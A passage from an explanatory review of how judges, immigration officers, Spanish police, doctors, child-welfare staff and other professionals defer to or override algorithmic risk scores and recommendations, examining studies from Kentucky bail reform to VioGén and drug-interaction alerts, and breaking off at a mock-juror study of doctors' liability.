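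Her second method compares only defendants near the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is about as risky as one with 14, but after June 2011 only the first came with a recommendation of leniency. Judges gave lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation can't explain the whole gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and people with 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate of lenient bail among defendants with 14 points.

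### Judges who had ignored the scores

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had never asked about it before the law, they received a new prediction along with the new recommendation, and both estimates would be too high.

Court records don't show what people discussed on the phone, so Albright inferred how often judges heard the risk level before the law. She used the cut-off between 5 and 6 points, where the level changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. After the law, when every judge was supposed to hear the level, being just on the low side raised the rate of lenient bail by 9.9 percentage points. Before the law, it raised the rate by 7.9 percentage points. If judges who heard the level reacted to it equally in both periods, they heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

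The law therefore introduced the level in the remaining 20%. If L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", the effect of the recommendation itself, in percentage points, is

R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L

L is at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.80), which assumes that the level caused the entire 6.5-point gap before the law, when judges heard the level in 80% of cases. R is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, so the recommendation increased lenient bail by about 30 to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

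This range treats the 80% as exact, but Albright calculated it from two estimates whose difference could be due to chance. If judges had heard the level in only half of cases before the law took effect, the same calculation would allow for the recommendation having no effect.

In her other check, which doesn't depend on the 80%, Albright looked at defendants who scored no points and were charged only with a misdemeanor, a less serious offence. They made up 7% of cases, and any judge could tell they were low-risk without hearing the risk level. Before the law, 66% of them got lenient bail. The law raised this share by about 15 percentage points, and new information about their risk is unlikely to be the reason.

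### Was it liability?

Albright told McKay that after June 2011, the recommendation let judges shift some of the blame for a lenient decision to the legislature, which Albright thinks protected them. In McLaughlin and Spiess's example, a judge whose loss from a wrongful release is 4 releases anyone whose risk is at or below 0.20. If shifting blame to the legislature reduced that loss to 3, the judge would release anyone whose risk is at or below 0.25.

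Cover of this kind reduces the blame a judge faces for mistakes made while following a recommendation, whereas a deviation penalty increases the blame for mistakes made while departing from one. In Kentucky, cover is the more plausible explanation. A judge who required money bail against the recommendation had little reason to fear being proved wrong, since nobody would learn how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

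Albright's model assumes that recommendations change either judges' predictions or the consequences of mistakes for judges. Her evidence counts against the first possibility but doesn't establish the second, because other mechanisms would also lead to more lenient bail for the defendants covered by the recommendation and no change for the others.

One alternative explanation is a default effect. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the Kentucky statute made release without secured bail the "presumptive default" for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law therefore created a default and political cover on the same day for the same people. Judges who used to start by asking how much money to demand might now start from release and need a reason to depart from it, without thinking about blame. Albright's comparisons can't distinguish this effect from liability. If a default was responsible,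 though, it was a weak one. The median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Some judges followed the default for more than 70% of these defendants, and others almost never did.

The legal duty to consider the risk level is a less convincing explanation. If the duty had made judges take the levels more seriously, the gap between low- and moderate-risk defendants should have widened noticeably, but it widened by only 2 points. This comparison would not detect judges who responded to the duty by becoming more lenient towards both groups. Judges may also have adopted the legislature's view of acceptable risk out of respect for it rather than fear of blame.

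Judges may also have followed the recommendation to avoid the effort of justifying a departure. Giving a reason took only a few words on the phone, but the whole decision took only minutes, so even that small effort might tip a close one. Results for the safest defendants fit this explanation slightly better than the idea that judges wanted protection from blame. Such protection matters most when a defendant may well offend, while giving a reason takes the same effort for any defendant, and lenient bail rose about as much for people with no risk factors as for low- and moderate-risk defendants in general. But a judge who would have demanded money from someone with no record was presumably worried about something, and protection from blame could have eased that worry. A court could test the effort explanation by requiring a reason for every bail decision, lenient or not. That would remove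 the extra work of departing from the recommendation but keep the protection it gives judges.

Kentucky provides strong evidence that an official recommendation can change professionals' decisions without giving them new information about the case. The evidence on why this happens is weaker. Liability is a plausible explanation, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the default.

### Immigration officers stop seeing recommendations to release

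On 5 June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people it wants to deport, stopped its risk tool from recommending release. The tool could still recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions made just before and just after the change, and found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

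After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. These must have included many people whom it would previously have recommended releasing or referred to a supervisor, so officers could now infer less about a person from a recommendation to detain. Officers overrode these recommendations only slightly more often than before, although they would have done so much more often if they had taken this into account. When they did override one, supervisors were more likely than before to overrule them.

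This looks like compliance bias, but ICE also changed the flight-risk scores at the same time, and Hausman could not separate their effect from that of the missing recommendation. Officers who saw a higher score might have detained someone because they believed it. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so some cases that a supervisor would once have considered afresh now came with a recommendation to detain. Albright avoided this problem in Kentucky because the method of calculating risk levels didn't change.

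Hausman also found that, before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. He knows of no court where judges defer so completely to a tool's detention recommendations. He suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain it, since ICE officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors who can reverse them. But the agency was detaining about 90% of people, so most recommendations to detain probably matched what officers would have done without the tool.

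An agency can also lower its override rate by changing the algorithm. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, citing government figures, reports that ICE officers overrode nearly 22% of recommendations in the tool's first year, and that changes to the algorithm in 2014 reduced this to 7.6%. If the revised tool recommended what officers already preferred, they may have been no more deferential than before.

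Clerical errors offer a more direct test of whether judges follow bad recommendations. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, the worksheets that some American courts use to calculate a recommended sentence. People sometimes made mistakes in the calculation, and the resulting recommendations, which were too high or too low, affected the sentences that judges imposed. This resembles the laboratory experiments that planted wrong advice, except that the judges were sentencing real people. The judges may not have noticed the errors, so the result doesn't show whether they trusted the worksheet or followed it to protect themselves.

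### Judges before an election

If judges follow recommendations to protect themselves, they should follow them more closely when their jobs are at risk. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this with bail judges who are elected in competitive partisan races. They compared 17 judges up for re-election in 2017 with 38 who weren't, using nearly 39,000 bail hearings from late 2016 to mid-2019.

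Just before the election, the judges who were running became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Judges are unlikely to have trusted the algorithm more for only a few months, so beliefs about its accuracy don't easily explain the rise. The additional detentions also made little difference to how many defendants missed court or were arrested again.

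The timing fits a penalty for deviating from the recommendation that grows as the election approaches. A simpler explanation also fits: judges become harsher before elections whether or not an algorithm advises them. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which judges gave longer sentences as re-election approached. A judge who wants to look tough on crime before an election will detain more high-risk defendants, whom the algorithm also recommends detaining. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could compare defendants just above and just below the score at which the recommendation changes, before and after the election. If judges only became harsher, they should have detained more people on both sides of that score before the election.

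### Frequent overrides, most of them unhelpful

Judges often don't follow algorithmic recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. For each defendant, judges saw a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for anyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and some form of release for everyone else.

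Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations. Because recommendations to release were far more common, the two kinds of override were almost equally frequent. In every 100 cases, about nine defendants were released and about ten detained against the tool's advice. These rates depend somewhat on which cases are included. In the sample for the election study, Angelova and colleagues report that 67% of defendants with a recommendation to detain were released, and that judges overrode 23% of all recommendations.

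Some of these overrides may not have been deliberate. The researchers counted defendants as released if they got out at any time before their case ended, including by paying bail. A judge therefore appears to have overridden a recommendation to detain if a risky defendant paid the high bail the judge had set, and a recommendation to release if a low-risk defendant could not pay a small one.

To test whether overrides improved decisions, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. This kept them from mistaking a preference for releasing more or fewer people than the tool's designers would for a poor understanding of risk. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or are arrested again. If the rate would have been 15% for the 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores, her choice of whom to release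 raised it by 3 percentage points.

Some of the people in the algorithm's 80% were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could compare judges who saw similar defendants. When a judge released almost everyone below a given risk score, they could see how nearly all of that group behaved. For each score, they compared release and misconduct rates across judges and extended the pattern to estimate what would happen if a judge released the entire group.

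They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

These figures rely on extrapolating beyond the observed release rates, although several methods gave similar results. They also depend heavily on the random assignment. If the researchers had ignored it and allowed for every way detained defendants might have behaved, the share of judges who did worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

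Most of these judges were averse to the algorithm by the definition used here. They regularly detained people it recommended releasing, even though they had professional experience, saw the recommendation in every case, and could have cited it if a released defendant committed a crime.

Judges who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. In a survey, they rated a defendant's race and other demographic facts as far more important than the more accurate judges did. The more accurate judges emphasized mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail far more. They were also much less likely to have worked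 in law enforcement.

The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Albright notes that these judges may have feared blame, since such a crime draws attention to lenient judges. If so, fear of blame led them to override the algorithm, even though a recommendation to release offers judges some protection from blame.

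### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This tool scores the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge received the scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases. The researchers also calculated the recommendation for the other cases, to see how often the judge's unaided decisions matched it.

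The judge decided against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, an effect unlikely to be due to chance. If the judge would have disagreed with about a third of the recommendations without seeing them, then the recommendations reversed about one in six of those disagreements, a deference rate of about 17%. This estimate comes from a working court, with a proper comparison group. It measures the combined effect of the scores and the recommendation, because the judge received both together.

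The information did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. These results may not conflict with those from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues used the algorithm to rank defendants and matched the number released to each judge's own release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. The studies also involved different tools and judges, so one algorithm may simply have been better than the other.

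In Dane County, the judge's frequent overrides were therefore reasonable on the whole. The same habit was harmful in the mid-Atlantic city.

### Virginia and the direction of overrides

Virginia gave its judges risk-based sentencing recommendations in 2002. To relieve crowded prisons, the legislature had asked for a tool to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them to probation or another lighter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found that the diversion rate among eligible offenders went only from 34% to 33%. The median judge diverted about 40% of the people whom the tool recommended diverting. The strictest judges diverted about 20% and the most lenient almost 70%, though some may have lacked alternatives to prison in their area.

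According to Stevenson and Doleac, as cited by Hausman, Virginia judges overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it. The table lists these rates alongside those from the other settings.

| Who decided | Lenient recommendations overridden | Harsh recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judges, mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Sentencing judges, Virginia | 57% | 27% |
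| Bail judges, Kentucky (median judge) | about two-thirds | none made |
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | well over half | almost none |

Where a comparison is possible, people mostly overrode recommendations that went against their usual practice. In the mid-Atlantic city, 83% of defendants were out of jail before trial, and judges tended to reject advice to detain. Virginia judges diverted only a third of eligible offenders and ICE released only a tenth of the people it held, and both usually rejected advice to be lenient.

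The results from Kentucky and Virginia also show that institutional endorsement can't fully explain compliance. Both legislatures backed leniency, but most judges still rejected it in most cases. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the backing of whoever controls a judge's career matters more. Voters elect judges in Kentucky and the legislature reappoints them in Virginia, and in both states judges risk losing their jobs if they seem soft on crime. In New Jersey, by contrast, judges are appointed by governors who championed bail reform. The jail population there fell sharply after the state introduced risk assessment, but this was one part of a much broader reform, so how judges are appointed may not be the reason.

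### How judges can be moved and still override often

A recommendation can change the level of risk a judge accepts without making it match the level the legislature wants. Suppose a judge releases defendants without money bail only if their risk is 0.20 or lower, and the legislature recommends doing so up to 0.50. Suppose also that the recommendation protects her from enough blame that she raises her limit to 0.25. She changes her decision only for defendants between 0.20 and 0.25, and she overrides the recommendation by still requiring money bail from everyone between 0.25 and 0.50. Her override rate would be high even though the recommendation affected her decisions.

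Albright's figures for Kentucky fit this pattern. The deference rate in the last column below, calculated from her estimates, shows what share of the defendants who would otherwise have faced money bail got lenient bail because of the change. It assumes that the recommendation made no judge harsher. Only the bottom row corrects for judges who hadn't heard the risk level before the law.

| Defendants | Lenient bail without the recommendation | Increase, in percentage points | Relative increase | Deference rate |
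|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at low or moderate risk | 31% | 15–17 | about 50% | 22–25% |
| Misdemeanor charge, no points | 66% | about 15 | 22% | about 44% |
| Near the cut-off, corrected | 16% | 4.6–6.2 | 30–40% | 5–7% |

The deference rate suggests that judges followed the recommendation more readily for the safest defendants, where they had the weakest reasons to disagree, than for defendants near the cut-off. For the safest defendants, the recommendation reversed nearly half of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it. Near the cut-off, judges still demanded money from more than nine in ten of those who would have faced it without the recommendation. The relative increase in lenient bail was larger near the cut-off because few defendants there had been getting it, so a small number of changed decisions made a large relative difference.

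A judge who stopped demanding money from a person with no record may have made a better decision for self-protective reasons. Albright's study doesn't test whether the judge's own information favoured money bail in these cases, so it is uncertain how much compliance bias the recommendation caused.

The change in bail decisions also had a limited effect on who stayed in jail. Stevenson and Doleac found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67% after the Kentucky law. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Presumably, many defendants who no longer had to pay would otherwise have found the money. Within a couple of years, the release rate had fallen below its pre-law level, although the recommendation was still in force.

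## Override records from other systems in use

American judges often override algorithmic recommendations, so the belief that professionals accept nearly all of them must come from other systems. The most cited example is VioGén, the software Spanish police use to estimate a woman's risk of another attack. Officers reportedly keep its estimate in about 95% of cases.

### From questionnaire to protection

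Spain launched VioGén in 2007. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of some 831,500 women, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the current rules for the system. An officer interviews the woman, looks for other evidence such as witnesses and police records, and fills in a questionnaire. The software weights each answer and adds up the weights.

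*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version, in which the total could reach about 77. A total of up to 9.4 meant negligible risk, up to 21.9 low, up to 34.7 medium, up to 45.3 high, and anything above that extreme. The designers chose the cut-offs partly so that the number of women at each level would match the protection police could provide.

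Each VioGén risk level comes with compulsory measures. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book from about 2018 by the system's developers, lists occasional phone calls for a woman at low risk and permanent guarding for one at extreme risk. A level is therefore a recommendation as well as a prediction, and an officer who raises it commits the police to more work.

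### One figure, repeated for a decade

According to the developers' book, the software summarises the answers after each assessment and asks whether the officer agrees with the resulting level. If she doesn't, she can choose another level and give her reasons. The book puts agreement at about 95% and credits the figure to Zurita Bayona, who wrote a 2014 doctoral thesis on predicting violence against women.

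Most later reports of the 95% figure lead back to the same thesis. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) attributes it to a study from 2014, and Eticas cites Zurita Bayona by name. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) credits it to Eticas, which had not measured it. In a New York Times investigation that The Star reprinted in 2024, Spanish officials said that police accept about 95% of the scores. The Star's follow-up, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), presents the figure as the newspaper's own finding. The officials may have had a newer count, but these six reports could also rest on a single measurement more than ten years old.

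The ministry has changed the tool several times since then. In 2019 it added a second calculation, which estimates the risk of a killing and can raise a woman's risk level automatically. AlgorithmWatch reports that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled after this change. The software now makes some increases that officers once had to make themselves, so the override rate could have fallen even if officers were no more deferential. A heavier workload could also have lowered it. Eticas cites work by Estévez Mendoza suggesting that officers relied on the score even more when the pandemic increased their workload.

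Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers left the score unchanged, which is different from saying that scores were left unchanged in 95% of cases. If 100 officers with equal caseloads each change one score in 20, they accept 95% of scores, but all of them have overridden the software. The acceptance rate is also 95% if 95 of them never change a score and the other five always do.

### Officers can raise a level but not lower it

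Eticas reports that officers could raise a level but not lower it. The developers' book mentions no such limit, so a different rule may have applied when Zurita Bayona collected the data. If officers could only raise levels, a 95% acceptance rate is even weaker evidence of deference.

Suppose an officer makes 200 assessments under a rule that lets her raise the software's level but not lower it. Left to herself, she would choose the software's level in 160 of them, a higher level in 10 and a lower one in 30. She raises the level all 10 times and has to accept the software's level in the other 30 disagreements. Her recorded acceptance rate is therefore 95%, and her deference rate over the 40 disagreements is 75%, although she never deferred when she had a choice.

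Another officer might think the level too low in 40 cases and raise it in only 10. Her acceptance rate would also be 95%, so nobody could use that figure to tell the two officers apart. But she would have given way by choice 30 times, each time leaving a woman with less protection than the officer thought necessary.

The judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model fears releasing a man against advice and being wrong. Under the upward-only rule, a Spanish officer can't take the equivalent risk, because she can't give a woman less protection than the software recommends. If she overrides it and is wrong, the police have wasted some patrols. The deviation penalty is therefore probably small and can't easily explain why she complies.

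She might instead comply because, if she leaves a low risk level in place and the man attacks, she can say she followed the system. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on such tools, told the New York Times that VioGén "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation. That protection is incomplete. In 2016, a man killed Stefany González Escarraman about a month after VioGén had put her at negligible risk, and her family later won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the danger and protect her.

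Raising a woman's risk level also creates more work for police. Under the current rules, they must reassess a woman at high risk within seven days, compared with 60 or 90 days for a woman at low risk. According to a police union, some officers are responsible for more than 100 women. Officers with that caseload have a reason to leave a level unchanged even if nobody would blame them for changing it.

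Officers may also disagree with the software without recording an override. Many questions call for judgment, such as whether the man is excessively jealous. The current rules let an officer add information by completing the first questionnaire as often as necessary before she sends the case to court, within 72 hours, and only the last version counts. But an officer who thought a level was wrong could also revise a doubtful answer until the level changed, and the file would then show that she agreed with the software. It isn't known whether officers do this. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in an American police department and a criminal court, where staff who used algorithms tended to use their discretion in less visible parts of their work.

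### VioGén 2

The ministry's rules for a new version, VioGén 2, took effect on 30 June 2025. They abolish the "negligible" risk level, so the software now rates every woman as being at low, medium, high or extreme risk. The ministry says the old label was inaccurate because some women who received it later suffered serious attacks. Police must also enter more information about each woman, and some women will receive a personalised protection plan.

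Sanz Gallardo describes the reform as expanding human oversight. The new rules state that the officer makes the final decision, whether or not she agrees with the software, but she still can't lower a level at the first assessment or later. She can raise one at the first assessment only if she has signs of danger that the questionnaire doesn't cover. If she thinks the software gives too little weight to a death threat she has already entered, the rules, read literally, give her no grounds to change the result.

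Officers have more freedom once the software has set the risk level. They can add protective measures to the compulsory ones. They can also close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and they have contacted the woman, reassessed her risk, and judged that the conditions for another attack are absent. Closing a case ends direct police monitoring, but the agency doesn't count it as overriding the software.

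Removing the negligible level could reduce overrides. Officers who used to raise women from negligible to low no longer need to, because low is now the software's lowest rating. If the override rate has fallen since June 2025, that alone would not show that officers have become more compliant.

### What officers learn about VioGén's mistakes

In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people turned away from a model after watching it err. Spanish officers have had many chances to hear about VioGén's failures. According to interior ministry figures in the New York Times investigation, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed. The newspaper found risk levels for 98 of them in judicial reports, and 55 of those 98 had been rated at negligible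 or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, but the ministry declined to disclose the levels of all 247.

These deaths don't show that officers would have done better without the software. The 55 women at the two lowest levels were 56% of the 98 killed, but those levels made up about 83% of active cases. If the active cases resemble the cases in the judicial reports, women at the higher levels were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women at the lower levels, even though they had more protection. The comparison is rough because a woman's level changes over time and the reports cover only some of the killings.

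A 2017 study by VioGén's developers also found that the software predicts better than chance. AlgorithmWatch reports a probability between 0.658 and 0.8 that it ranks a case with a new attack above one without, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Whether officers should override it more often depends on how well they would predict the same attacks unaided, which the study doesn't measure.

An individual officer sees few of the worst mistakes. VioGén has about 31,000 police users, and there has been less than one killing per hundred users since 2007. Further attacks are much more common, but an attack on a woman rated low risk doesn't necessarily mean the rating was wrong, since some women at low risk will still be attacked. Officers also can't tell when a risk rating was too high. If police guard a woman and nobody attacks her, they don't know whether they prevented an attack or she was never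 in danger.

### Doctors who dismiss drug alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription that might interact badly with another drug the patient takes, the hospital's ordering system displays a warning, which the doctor can usually dismiss with a click or a short reason. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on drug safety alerts, including interaction warnings, and found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of the alerts.

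These percentages can't be compared directly with VioGén's. A warning appears only after the doctor has entered an order that conflicts with the software's rules, so her own decision is known and the percentages cover only disagreements, while VioGén's 95% includes all the cases in which the officer and the software agreed from the start. If the doctor changes the order whenever she doesn't dismiss the warning, dismissal rates of 49 to 96% correspond to deference rates of 4 to 51%.

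The method of counting can greatly change an override rate. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined about 2 million outpatient medication orders. Nearly 8% triggered an alert, and doctors dismissed 53% of the alerts. The doctors therefore went against the software on only about 4% of all orders, which is slightly less often than Spanish police officers override VioGén, where the rate is also a share of all assessments.

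Nanji and colleagues also reviewed a sample of the alerts that doctors dismissed and judged about half of the dismissals appropriate. The share ranged from 12% for recommendations about patients with poor kidney function to 92% for allergy warnings.

Doctors can often tell when an alert is a false alarm. If a patient has taken two drugs together for years without harm, a warning about the combination is of little use. The software may still repeat it each time the doctor renews the prescription, so one sensible judgment can produce many recorded overrides. Doctors with this experience would learn to expect false alarms, much as the students did in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

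Fear of blame doesn't explain this pattern well. A doctor who dismisses a warning and then harms the patient leaves a record of the warning, so her deviation penalty should be larger than a Spanish officer's. She may still dismiss most warnings because serious harm is rare, or because accepting them all would leave patients without drugs they need.

### Wrong scores in child-welfare screening

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at the Department of Human Services decide whether to investigate calls about suspected child abuse or neglect. An algorithm gives them a risk score for each family. Lee and colleagues cite a study of these decisions by De-Arteaga and colleagues, who used a fault that had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

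The fault created conditions close to those in experiments where researchers plant wrong advice, but with real families. The staff did better than the participants in Sele and Chugunova's online experiment, perhaps because the staff had information that the algorithm lacked. They could listen to the caller and read the family's file, so even without knowing about the fault, they could notice that a score didn't fit the case.

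This result shows that staff overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones, but it doesn't give a deference rate. In a hypothetical case, staff override 40 of every 100 wrong scores. If they would have decided differently in 50 of those 100 cases without seeing the scores, they deferred in 10 of 50 disagreements, a rate of 20%. If they would have decided differently in 80, they deferred in 40 of 80, a rate of 50%.

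Requiring a supervisor's approval may also have mixed effects. Asking for approval takes time, which should discourage overrides. But a worker whose supervisor agrees with her no longer bears sole responsibility if the decision turns out badly, which could make her less afraid to override.

Lee and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the county's algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which reports about Black and white children were investigated. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9%. The staff evidently did more than approve the algorithm's results, though the smaller gap doesn't show that they were better than the algorithm at finding children in danger.

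### Managers who set clearance prices

Retail managers also override recommendations. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and de Tejada Cuenca studied managers at the fashion chain Zara who set clearance prices with the help of a system that recommends markdowns. The managers were free to choose other prices and often did. They followed the system more closely after the company changed how it presented expected revenue.

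A manager sees within days how well a coat sells, but only at the price she chose. If she cuts the price further than the system recommended and every coat sells, she may conclude she was right, although the recommended price might have brought in more money. Quick feedback doesn't necessarily correct a manager who overrides too often. The sales data also don't show what price she would have set without a recommendation, so researchers can't use them to calculate a deference rate.

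### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues studied admissions officers who had scores from 1 to 10 for applications but no recommendations to override. The university introduced the scores after it stopped requiring standardised test results, to help officers direct their attention during a season with more applications. Officers could, for example, read the high-scoring applications first.

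To find out whether the scores affected decisions, Lee and colleagues trained two models in the same way on slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants (14,305 of 19,545). For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which score the officers would see. This let them show officers the higher score for some applicants and the lower score for others without using a model that they knew to be worse.

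When the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose higher score was displayed and 4.0% of those whose lower score was displayed. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If officers had relied on the scores, the effect should have grown with the gap between them, but some estimates for large gaps were positive and others negative.

The experiment doesn't rule out a modest influence. Its margin of error runs from a fall of 0.2 percentage points in an applicant's chances to a rise of 1.1, which would be a relative increase of more than a quarter. For nearly half of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, the two scores differed by a single point, and an officer might reasonably treat a 6 and a 7 as the same. Among the strongest applicants, who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the estimated effect was slightly negative.

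Even if the choice of score made no difference, the officers may not have been averse to the algorithm. The models predicted whom the university would admit, using its past decisions and information that was mostly in the application. The officers also had recommendation letters, which the models did not use. An officer who had read the grades and essays might learn so little from the prediction that ignoring it would not be a mistake.

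Every officer saw one score or the other, so the experiment can't show what they would have decided without a score. The scores might have changed which applications they read first or how long they spent on each, but comparing the two scores wouldn't reveal either effect. Without a group that saw no score, the experiment also can't provide a deference rate.

Advisers at Georgia State University, who use an algorithm that identifies students in need of help, also seem to rely heavily on their own knowledge. In a randomised trial there, cited by Lee and colleagues, Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisers plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to target about two-thirds of their interventions.

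### Comparing the systems

The table compares the five main systems on the features that might explain why staff follow or override them.

| System | Override rate and how it was counted | If nobody acts | What an override costs | Whether errors become visible | Status of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | About 5% of all assessments | The software's level stands | Giving reasons, and more protection work | New attacks do; needless protection doesn't | Compulsory, with ministry endorsement |
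| Drug alerts | 49–96% of alerts; about 4% of all orders in the study by Nanji and colleagues | The order waits for the doctor | Usually a click or a short reason | Many false alarms do; harm avoided rarely does | Installed by the hospital; doctors may dismiss alerts |
| Allegheny | No overall rate; higher when scores were wrong | Staff must still decide | In some cases, a supervisor's approval | Mainly if the family comes to the county's attention again | Supplied by the county; staff decide |
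| Zara | Frequent, counted against recommended prices | A manager must still set the price | Possibly lost revenue | Only for the price chosen | Supplied by the company; following it is optional |
| Admissions | None, because there is no recommendation | Officers must still decide | Nothing | Rarely, since rejected applicants study elsewhere | Supplied by the university as one input |

Defaults could explain the contrast between VioGén and drug alerts. The Spanish officer starts with the software's level and has to act to change it, while the doctor starts with her own order and has to act to accept the warning. People often seem to keep the initial decision. The admissions scores set no default and had little detectable effect. But most Kentucky judges usually departed from the default in the state's bail law, so a default doesn't guarantee compliance.

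The visibility of errors explains less. Doctors see many false alarms and dismiss many alerts, as it predicts, but police officers reportedly still accept VioGén's risk levels even though its failures have made national news. Officers might behave differently if the failures occurred in their own cases, but the reports on VioGén don't show whether they would.

An employer or ministry supplied all five systems, so institutional endorsement can't distinguish them. They differ more in the consequences the organisation attaches to the output. A VioGén level triggers compulsory protection, while an admissions score has no automatic consequence. The comparison also can't show whether people treat advice differently when they have sought it, because none of these professionals had to ask for the tool's output.

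Even if one feature matched the override rates perfectly, that would not show that it caused them. There are only five systems, and they differ in many other ways, including the profession, the stakes and the quality of the algorithm. The features may also be responses to how staff behave. An agency might require a supervisor's approval because its staff override too often, or drop the requirement because they almost never do. In the first case, the approval requirement would be associated with frequent overrides even though it reduced them. Agencies can also adjust the algorithm to match what staff already prefer, as ICE may have done with its detention tool.

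Only the drug alerts provide a deference rate, at 4 to 51%, but the estimates for bail judges in Dane County and Kentucky fall within that range. In these settings, professionals who disagreed with the algorithm mostly kept to their own decision. Professionals' reputation for near-total compliance comes largely from VioGén, where nobody knows how often officers disagreed with the system.

The Spanish ministry could test whether officers decide differently when they record their own level before seeing the software's. It could ask them to do this in a random sample of cases, then compare the final levels with those in other cases. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, told the New York Times that people should state their decision before they see the AI's.

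## Interviews, surveys and mock trials about blame

Override records don't show whether a Spanish officer leaves a risk level unchanged to avoid blame. To test whether people blame professionals more for mistakes they make when going against an algorithm's advice, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors, mostly in cases about doctors. They have also interviewed judges, court staff and other professionals about why they follow or override algorithms.

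### Doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Each participant read one version and rated whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, on a scale from 1 to 7 where a higher rating means less blame.

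The table gives the average ratings from the 1,356 people who passed the researchers' checks.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended that dose | AI had recommended the other dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| Difference | 0.68 | 0.68 | |

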